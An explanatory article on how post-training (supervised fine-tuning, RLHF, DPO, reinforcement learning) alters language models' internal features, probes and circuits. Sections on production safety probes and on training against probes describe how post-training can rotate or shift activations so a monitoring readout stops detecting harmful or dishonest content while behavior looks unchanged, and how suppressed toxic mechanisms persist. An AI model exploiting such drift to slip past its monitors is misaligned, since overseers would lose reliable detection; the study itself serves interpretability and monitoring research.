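# How Much Fine-Tuning and RLHF Change a Language Model's Pretrained Features

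## Features, readouts and post-training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training covers all later training, in which the base model learns to follow instructions, hold a conversation, refuse some requests or solve mathematical problems. A base model post-trained to be an assistant is called a chat model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

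Post-training's effects inside a model are harder to see than its effects on behavior. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as the sentiment of a review or the harmfulness of a request, correspond to patterns in the numbers a base model computes. How much post-training alters these patterns is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as an alteration.

### Activations and directions

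A program first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a linear projection of the current vector and adds the result back to the vector. Attention layers also bring in information from other tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 entries.

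The individual entries of an activation mean little, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual neurons are poor units too, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces this finding through both artificial and biological networks. Researchers therefore usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and say the feature "fires" when an activation lies far along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, whose activations lie far along directions for furriness and pointed ears, among thousands of others. These directions can coexist because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space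 with so many dimensions.

Suppose a toy model has three-dimensional activations. Two harmful prompts produce (4, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 2), and two harmless ones produce (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). The harmful activations average (3, 1, 2) and the harmless ones average (1, 0, 0). The harmfulness direction in this model is the harmful average minus the harmless average, (2, 1, 2), which is spread across all three coordinates.

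Directions approximate many concepts well but some poorly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness and political perspective among the features that researchers have found as directions, while days of the week form a circle and numbers in two-digit addition form a spiral. How a concept is defined also affects how well a linear classifier can detect it. In a small model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers for "black or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while those for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%.

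### Building a readout

A readout is a fixed rule that turns an activation into a score for one concept. The most common readout is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the activation x by a matching weight in w, adds up the products, and adds an offset b to give the score w·x + b.

The simplest way to get the weights is to take the difference of means, computed above as w = (2, 1, 2). Putting the cutoff halfway between the two averages gives b = −6.5. A new prompt with activation (3, 0, 1) scores 2·3 + 1·0 + 2·1 − 6.5 = +1.5, which is above zero, so the readout classifies the prompt as harmful. The four original prompts score +6.5, +2.5, −3.5 and −5.5.

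Logistic regression instead converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the labels of the training examples as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. If it had arrived at the weights above, the score of +1.5 would mean an 82% probability of harm. The two methods can produce different directions. For example, one coordinate might rise with both harmfulness and prompt length, and a second with length only. If the harmful and harmless prompts are equally long on average, the difference of means points along the first coordinate alone. Logistic regression gives the second coordinate a negative weight, because subtracting length makes harm easier to detect. It is the better detector, but its weight vector is no longer the direction in which activations move when a prompt becomes more harmful. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping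 & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, make this distinction because they want to change what a model depends on. On an image-classification task, they found the difference of means better for that purpose than the trained probes they tried.

Researchers usually grade a readout by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The toy readout ranks all four harmful–harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. If the last harmless prompt scored +3 instead of −5.5, one of the four pairs would be ranked incorrectly and the AUROC would be 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff.

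### Dictionaries of features

A probe needs a concept chosen in advance and labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them. The version that Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use works in two steps:

- Encoder: z = TopK(E(x − c) + a). The matrix E turns the activation x into one number per dictionary entry, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The vectors a and c are learned offsets.
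- Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of the matrix D is one direction, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of the few columns whose numbers survived.

Training minimises the loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the toy space, with the offsets at zero, a dictionary containing the unit directions (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1, 0, 0) could reconstruct (4, 1, 2) exactly as 3 times the first plus 2 times the second. Galichin and colleagues gave their dictionaries 65,536 entries and let 100 be active at a time.

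Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Many latents fire on something a person can name, such as Python programming, but the loss doesn't require this, so a latent is best treated as an estimate of a feature. A variant called the crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models together, which helps researchers search for features that only one of them has.

### What each stage of post-training rewards

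Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations with the same objective as in pretraining. The loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the example. The gradient therefore raises the probability of the example text, token by token, whoever wrote it.

Preference training works on whole responses. In the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then has the language model write responses, scores them with the reward model, and makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. Let m be the log of how much more probable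 the preferred response has become since the start of training, minus the same quantity for the rejected response. The DPO loss is −log σ(βm), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the logistic function and β is a constant. Its gradient pushes the preferred response's probability up and the rejected one's down, with weight βσ(−βm). The weight is 0.88β at βm = −2, where the model has shifted towards the rejected response, and 0.12β at βm = +2, where it has shifted towards the preferred one. Because the loss depends only on the difference m, both responses can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor, as Lambert points out.

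When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can train a model without preference data. In its basic form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards checks only whether the final answer is correct and ignores the steps that led to it, so it gives the model little information to learn from. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that learning stalls in GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this type, when every sampled answer to a question earns the same reward.

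Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote. DeepSeek made its distilled R1 models this way, using about 800,000 samples. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a target at every token, which is a much denser signal than one reward per answer. Several recent training recipes end with on-policy distillation. Kimi K3's developers used it to merge nine specialist teachers into one student, and DeepSeek used it to merge more than ten for V4.

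A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is one of two common techniques that limit how much this training can change a model. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a low-rank correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The other device, the KL penalty, acts on outputs. RLHF maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one it started from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual per-token estimate of the penalty as β times the increase in the chosen token's log-probability from the reference model to the trained one. Doubling a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 adds about 0.69β to the penalty. A large β keeps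 the model near its starting point. Reinforcement learning also seems to keep the model fairly close without the penalty, since the model trains on text it already tends to produce. In the experiments in *RL's Razor* (2025), reinforcement learning reached the same task performance as supervised fine-tuning with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model.

Neither low-rank updates nor KL penalties protect a feature directly. A low-rank update can still rotate the one direction that a readout uses, and a KL penalty constrains the model's output probabilities, which many different internal representations could produce.

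### What it means for a feature to change

At least four things might happen to the toy harmfulness feature, with its direction (2, 1, 2) and its readout, during a hypothetical round of post-training.

A feature's direction can turn. Suppose harmful prompts now average (3, 2, 1) while the harmless average is unchanged, so that the new direction is (2, 2, 1). Cosine similarity measures the turn by multiplying the old and new directions entry by entry, summing the products, and dividing by both lengths. Here that is 8/(3·3) = 0.89, an angle of 27°. The old readout still works almost as well, because the gap between the average scores of the two classes shrinks only from 9 to 8. Movement perpendicular to the readout's weights doesn't change the score. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar pattern in real models, where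 a harmfulness direction turned by 17° to 35° while the AUROC of the old probe barely changed. However, a few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate the cosine. For one pair of models, the unscaled cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used to compute it.

The feature can also fire on new inputs. After safety training, it might respond to a nurse's question about overdoses that did not activate it before. The direction and the readout's computation are the same, but a high score now indicates something different. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and found latents from a base model's dictionary that became active on harmful instructions in the chat version.

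Later layers can use the feature differently after post-training. In a base model, a harmfulness feature might help predict the next line of a crime novel, while in the chat model the same feature might trigger a refusal. If the activations at a layer have not changed, every readout there gives the same scores as before, so probing that layer cannot reveal the difference. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as removing the activation's component along the feature's direction and checking whether the output changes. Fel and colleagues distinguish what a model encodes from what it relies on. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it.

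Finally, a fixed readout can stop identifying the feature correctly. In the mildest case, the scores only shift. Subtracting (2, 1, 1) from every activation lowers every toy score by 7, so the harmful prompts now score −0.5 and −4.5. The readout then flags nothing, but its AUROC is still 1, and moving the cutoff would repair it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a shift in the opposite direction in real models after reinforcement learning. It used a probe for whether a problem's answer can be derived, with a positive score meaning "derivable". The probe was fitted on a base model, where it was 99% accurate. In ten of the trained models, underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, on the wrong side of the cutoff, but derivable ones averaged +22 to +27, and the AUROC was still 0.92–0.99.

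More severe losses can't be fixed by changing the cutoff alone. For example, if harmful prompts came to lie at +3 and −3 along some axis and harmless ones at 0, the two groups would have the same average and no linear readout along that axis could separate them, though squaring the coordinate would. Fel and colleagues therefore grade what is left in five steps, trying each of these in order: the original readout unchanged, a linear readout refitted on the new model, a nonlinear readout at the same layer, a readout at another layer, and a separate model that examines only the text. If the original readout fails but a refitted one succeeds, the concept is still in the activations and only the readout needs updating.

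### Why the answer matters

Companies already rely on readouts. Google DeepMind runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Probes need little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway, and the paper's best probe outperformed prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the model had not changed. Post-training adds a second source of error, which is dangerous when it goes unnoticed. If all of a probe's scores drift below the cutoff, it raises no alerts, just as it would if there were no harmful requests. The obvious remedy is to refit the probe for each new model, but this requires collecting labelled prompts and extracting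 activations every time.

Some researchers use a model's own concepts to train it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) turns probe scores into a reward for factually correct claims. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains low-rank adapters to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty, with a KL penalty to limit other changes to the model. The probe has to stay accurate while the model is trained on its score. Otherwise, a falling score may mean that the model behaves better, or only that its activations have changed so that the probe no longer detects the concept.

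## How far post-training moves weights and activations

Post-training can change a readout's scores only by changing the activations it reads. Activations change because weights change, but the two changes are only loosely related, and different measures of either one can disagree.

### Measures of change

Let ΔW be a weight matrix after training minus the same matrix before. Researchers usually measure its size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which it acts. The share of updated parameters is the fraction of its entries that are nonzero, and this does not determine the rank. For example, adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix updates 0.1% of the parameters and gives ΔW full rank, while adding 0.01 to every entry updates all of them and gives ΔW rank 1.

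For activations, researchers run the same tokens through both models and compare the two vectors at the same layer, using their cosine similarity or the distance between them. A few large coordinates can dominate the cosine, so it can stay high even when the other coordinates change a lot. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although their last two coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0. Similarly, if an activation of length 100 moves by 2 at a right angle to itself, the cosine is 0.9998. That movement is enough to put a prompt on the wrong side of a readout's cutoff if it lies along the readout's direction and harmful and harmless prompts differ by only 1 along that direction. Averaging over prompts can also hide changes. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures drift as the distance between two models' mean activations on a dataset,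 which would be zero if half the prompts moved one way and half moved equally far the other way.

Weight measures are even less directly related to behavior. A large weight change has no effect if it acts only on activations that never occur, while a small change can have a large effect. *RL's Razor* tested the size of the weight change, the sparsity of the update and the rank of the gradient as predictors of how much a model forgets, and none worked consistently. KL divergence from the original model on the new task was a better predictor, explaining 71% of the variance in the language-model experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation, 0.52, between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks, which corresponds to about 27% of the variance.

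### Why the change may be small

Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Reinforcement learning often uses a rate of around 10⁻⁶, against 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the supervised fine-tuning experiments of *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, so rounding removes part of the movement. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values lie 0.00006 apart, so a weight has to move by 0.00003 before its stored value changes. That takes about 30 steps in the same direction at a rate of 10⁻⁶, but two at 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that over 99.4% of stored weights stayed the same from step to step while GRPO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, even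 though the optimiser kept 32-bit copies in which small changes add up.

Limiting how much a training step can change a model's outputs also limits how far its weights can move. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a small step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, the weights move by at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to any direction in which the step can go. Cutting K to a quarter therefore halves the bound. The bound requires μ to be above zero, so it doesn't limit movement in directions that have no effect on the outputs.

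An explicit KL penalty seems to do little to keep weights unchanged in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and found 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the training text mattered much more, and it explains the paper's results better than the choice of algorithm does. The loss −log p pulls on the correct token's score with strength 1 − p, which is 0.05 for a token the model considered 95% likely and 0.95 for one it considered 5% likely. Text sampled from the model itself contains few such unlikely tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

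### Feature distortion in a two-layer linear model

Gradients also act only along directions that occur in the training inputs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show this in a model simple enough to analyse on paper. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a vector v, the head, turns the features into a prediction v·Bx. Let eᵢ = v·Bxᵢ − yᵢ be the error on training example i. The loss is Σ eᵢ², and its gradient with respect to B is

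2 Σ eᵢ v xᵢᵀ.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then every xᵢ·u is zero. Multiplying the gradient by u gives 2 Σ eᵢ v (xᵢ·u), which is therefore also zero, so gradient descent never changes Bu. The features of inputs along u keep their pretrained values, while the features of the training inputs change.

This keeps the unused features intact but can still make the predictions that depend on them wrong, because the head changes too. Suppose x has two coordinates, B is the single row (1, 1), and the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained features are perfect, so the model only needs a head of v = 2. Every training input lies along the first coordinate. Training the head alone finds v = 2, which is right everywhere. Training everything from v = 0 increases both v and the first entry of B, b₁. With very small steps, v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, so b₁²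 − v² keeps its initial value of 1. Training stops when vb₁ = 2, at b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25. The model is then right on all the training inputs, but it predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1), because the second entry of B is still 1 and v is too small.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in the image classifiers of the time. On ten test sets that differed from the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, while a linear probe on frozen features averaged 66.2%. On data like the training set, fine-tuning scored higher, with 85.1% against 82.9%. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network beat both methods, with 68.9% on the differing test sets and 85.7% on data like the training set. The toy model behaves the same way, since starting from v = 2 leaves no error and so no gradient.

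The result carries over to language models only in part. Deep networks mix their inputs, so few prompts are perpendicular to everything in the training data. In one of Kumar and colleagues' image models, fine-tuning moved the features by 0.0188 on average for images like the training set and 0.0167 for the shifted ones. The linear model would predict no movement in directions the training set lacks. Post-training also normally keeps the base model's output layer, so there is no untrained head whose early errors could distort the features. Reward models are an exception because they need a new head that outputs a score.

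### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

In public checkpoints, Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had updated only about 5% to 30% of the parameters, while supervised fine-tuning had updated 85% to 94%. Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning from a base model, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged. The reinforcement learning updates were spread over almost all the weight matrices and had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, unlike LoRA updates, which are low-rank. The researchers then repeated two runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time and freezing the rest. The resulting models matched the originals to within 10⁻⁴ in every weight and did as well or better on average in tests.

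These shares depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. But a weight near 0.001 can move to the next bfloat16 value with a smaller change than that, so the rule misses some real updates. Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the 10⁻⁵ tolerance to some of the same checkpoints, which makes a direct comparison possible:

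| Checkpoint | Training | Unchanged, 10⁻⁵ tolerance | Unchanged, identical bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, on teacher text | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, code | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| ProRL | Long reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | not measured | 38.4% |

The stricter count lowers the reinforcement-learning figures by about 24 percentage points, so the 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is probably too high as well. ProRL is the clearest exception to sparse updates. Its developers trained it for over 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and more than 60% of its weights changed. Wu and colleagues also found that the share of updated weights grew during PPO training, and that 60% of weights were unchanged in one supervised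 model but only 47% in one reinforcement-learning model. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Sparse updates thus seem to result largely from small weight changes and low-precision storage, and there is little reason to expect them in much longer runs.

A more robust difference is how far training rotates the main directions of each weight matrix, the ones along which it stretches its inputs most. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rotates them only slightly and supervised fine-tuning much more, including in two Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematical performance. The long ProRL run, like the shorter ones, rotated them only slightly, even though it changed most of the model's weights.

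Activations also moved much less under reinforcement learning than under distillation. In an appendix, Tsatsos compares four base models with successors trained by reinforcement learning alone and with the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models. The average cosine between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998 for reinforcement learning, an angle of about 1°. For distillation it was between 0.79 and 0.96, or 16° to 38°. Tsatsos treats these numbers as preliminary. The run was less fully documented than the main study, which left out the reinforcement-learning checkpoints because they had changed so little. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the amount and source of the training data, since the distilled models had learned from another model's text.

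Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a more even comparison in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained each of four chat models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and on code, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the models' scores on 15 aspects of behavior, such as refusal and truthfulness, by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for GRPO. For seven concepts, they also measured the distance between the models' average activations on positive and negative examples. Supervised fine-tuning shrank this distance for refusal and power-seeking but hardly changed it for stereotyping, while GRPO largely preserved the distances. Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning undid some of the shrinkage. In one Qwen model, the distance for refusal was 87% of the original under a weak penalty and 92% under stronger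 ones. The measure doesn't account for the spread within each group of examples, so a shorter distance doesn't necessarily make a concept harder to detect.

During supervised fine-tuning, activations kept moving away from those of the starting model even while some behaviors, such as sycophancy, partly recovered. A return to earlier behavior therefore does not necessarily mean that the activations have returned to their earlier state.

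The effect of preference training depends on the method and the model family. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three small chat models using low-rank adapters. PPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, mostly preserved the arrangement of features. DPO rotated features shared by the original and trained models, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, weakened them. The ORPO result may reflect damage more than preference learning, because one model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The effects also varied between model families, so a finding about DPO in Llama may not hold in Qwen.

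### Where in the network the change occurs

Elcock and colleagues cite a 2020 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, which found that fine-tuning affects some layers more than others. In recent models, how evenly the layers change depends on whether one measures weights or activations. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of updated weights in every layer, apart from the normalisation parameters, which hardly changed. Wu and colleagues found much the same in the intermediate layers of models trained with reinforcement learning. Those models had few updates to the token embeddings or the output layer, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed the output layer substantially.

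Post-training changes activations more towards the end of the network. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and its GRPO checkpoints together, so each latent kept the same direction across them. The largest change in any latent's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. They rescaled each layer's activations beforehand, so larger vectors in late layers alone don't explain the difference. In a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also found the most drift in the middle and final layers, which are closest to the new head.

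Weight updates spread evenly across layers could produce this pattern. Because the residual stream is a running total, an activation at layer 27 contains the changes from 27 layers, while one at layer 6 contains those from only six. Heavier training can change every layer, though. In the distilled models Tsatsos studied, the harmfulness direction had rotated at every depth. Reading a concept from an earlier layer would avoid some of the change, but only if the concept is already detectable there. In the two smaller model families, Tsatsos's selection procedure typically picked layers 17 and 18, somewhat past the middle.

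### A rotation that leaves behavior unchanged

If training rotated all the activations passed from one layer to the next, and rotated the next layer's weights to match, the model's behavior would not change. For example, an activation of (3, 1) read by weights (2, 1) gives 7. Rotating both by 90° turns the activation into (−1, 3) and the weights into (−1, 2), and the result is still 7, but the cosine between the old and new activations is zero. A readout with weights (1, 0) would score the activation 3 before the rotation and −1 after it, although a refitted readout would work as well as before.

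Whether rotating a model's features counts as a change depends on the measure. Rotation preserves the size and rank of any update to the weights, but it can turn a sparse update into a dense one. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between two sets of features as the smallest one obtainable after rotating either set, so a rotation alone counts as no change. It also leaves CKA, one of the measures in the reward-model study, unchanged, because CKA compares how similar the inputs are to one another within each model, and rotation preserves those similarities.

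Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The overlap between the weights updated in this run and those updated in a normal run fell to chance level in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others.

Ordinary post-training has no particular tendency to produce or prevent a rotation of this kind, because the loss and any KL penalty are the same at every angle. If the readout's score is added to the loss, the loss depends on the angle, and a rotation can lower it without changing the model's behavior.

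## Whether fine-tuning reweights existing mechanisms or builds new ones

The size of a change in weights or activations is weak evidence of whether the computation is new, so researchers also compare mechanisms before and after training. A mechanism is the set of components that together carry out one computation, and a circuit is a mechanism written out as a list of those components and the connections between them. The components are attention heads and neurons. Attention heads work in parallel within each attention layer and copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Neurons make up the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers. Each neuron responds to one pattern in the activation and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how well the pattern matches.

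Suppose three attention heads let a base model recall which object is in which box, and fine-tuning makes the model better at this. Under reweighting, the same three heads do the same jobs but produce stronger outputs. Fine-tuning might also recruit four more heads to do those jobs alongside the first three. Or it might replace the mechanism, so that the model finds the object in a different way and removing the three original heads makes no difference. A readout fitted on the base model is most likely to keep working under reweighting, because reweighting mostly stretches or shrinks activations along directions the model already used.

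### Activation patching

Activation patching overwrites a component's output to measure what the component contributes. An example prompt is "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the", which a model should continue with "apple".

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the probability of "apple", say 0.8.
2. Run it on a second prompt that asks about Box Q instead, and save the output of one head.
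3. Run the first prompt again with the saved output in place of that head's own output, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the probabilities. If "apple" falls to 0.3, the head carries information that the answer depends on.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) scores such a change relative to the original probability, here (0.3 − 0.8)/0.8 = −0.625. The paper patches single paths between components, which also shows which heads feed into which others. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because some models have backup heads that take over when the main ones fail.

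The same researchers introduced cross-model activation patching. They run the fine-tuned model on a prompt, save the output of one attention head, and use it to replace the output of the same head in the base model on the same prompt. If the base model's answers improve, the saved output contains something that training improved. The method works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways. If training had rotated the residual stream, the base model's later layers would not process the inserted vector correctly. A successful patch is therefore also evidence that training preserved the directions the base model uses to encode that information.

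### The same circuit, made stronger

Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it handle prompts about seven boxes. In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads. To test it alone, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output and left the MLPs in place. They then ran the same test on these 72 heads in the three fine-tuned models.

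| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. The identified heads also had the same roles in all four models. Some find the position of the right object in the prompt, others pass that position on, and the rest attend to it and copy the object.

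The 89% for Goat-7B is too high as a measure of how much of the improvement lies in the old heads. If those heads had not improved, they would still have reached 80% of the model's accuracy (0.66/0.82). Their accuracy rose by 0.07, while the whole model's rose by 0.16, so more than half of the gain depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads performed the same roles as the old ones. Fine-tuning on arithmetic thus strengthened and enlarged the mechanism without changing how it works.

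Cross-model patching supports this. Inserting the outputs of the last group of heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the arithmetic model's, so Llama-7B could use those outputs without modification. The result doesn't show which step of the circuit improved, because the outputs of the last heads also reflect any improvements in earlier heads.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) followed a circuit through much longer training. GPT-2-small, a 2019 base model with 144 heads, completes "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". Name mover heads copy a name into the output, and inhibition heads steer them away from the name that occurs twice. The model's raw score for the correct name exceeded its score for the repeated one by 3.55 before fine-tuning on such sentences,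 by 11.56 after three epochs (passes through the data), and by 26.83 after a hundred.

New heads joined the circuit and performed the same roles as the original ones. One former backup head became a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. But the new heads' contribution to the difference fell from 2.2 after three epochs to 0.41 after a hundred, so most of the growth came from the original heads. Even the heads that lower the correct name's score became stronger, which suggests that training amplified the whole circuit instead of selecting its useful parts.

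### Old computations behind new behavior

In both of these cases, training rewarded something the model already did, but when training rewards different behavior, the old computation can remain in the model unused. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using models whose abilities they knew in advance. They studied transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from explicit instructions, and small models trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

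In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, models learned in pretraining to count the letter a and saw almost no examples of counting b. Fine-tuning then trained them to count b, using strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a. Counting the a's and adding one gives the right answer for all of these strings, such as "abbab", but gives 2 instead of 4 for "abbbb". With a small learning rate, the models learned this shortcut. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored their ability to count a and impaired their ability to count b, and a linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues call the added neurons a wrapper around the old ability.

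They also fine-tuned models back to the old task. If the old mechanism is still present, this should take fewer steps than learning the task from scratch. In one test, small models had learned to write children's stories with plot twists, and fine-tuning then taught them to avoid twists. One of these models still put a twist in 12% of its stories, and after 30 steps of training to write twists again, it put one in 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. After 3,000 steps the two had roughly converged, at 75% and 81%.

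The wrapper result depends on the training settings. The small learning rate was a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe for the old count became less accurate in models that had hardly seen the new task. In the compiled models, the attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was high and the data offered no shortcut.

The best-known example from preference training concerns toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-medium with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. An MLP neuron computes m = σ(k·x), where x is the current activation, k is the pattern the neuron responds to and σ is a nonlinear function. It then adds m times a fixed vector v to the residual stream, and in some neurons v makes swear words more likely. DPO cut the average toxicity score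 from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every parameter vector, including the toxic ones, kept a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with its original.

The activations x had shifted so that they matched the toxic neurons' patterns less well, because of changes to many neurons in earlier layers that were inactive on the prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron's m is slightly below zero, so moving its v slightly in one direction pushes x in the opposite direction. For example, if 1,000 neurons have m = −0.1 and each v moves by −0.02 along some direction, x moves by +2 along it. These small weight changes add up to a shift large enough to bypass the toxic neurons.

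To confirm that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied k by ten in seven of them, and toxicity returned to 0.458. But this would probably have raised toxicity no matter how DPO had lowered it, so it doesn't show that the bypass was the main cause. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether it was by setting the activity of the base model's 256 most toxic neurons to the average level after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2-medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

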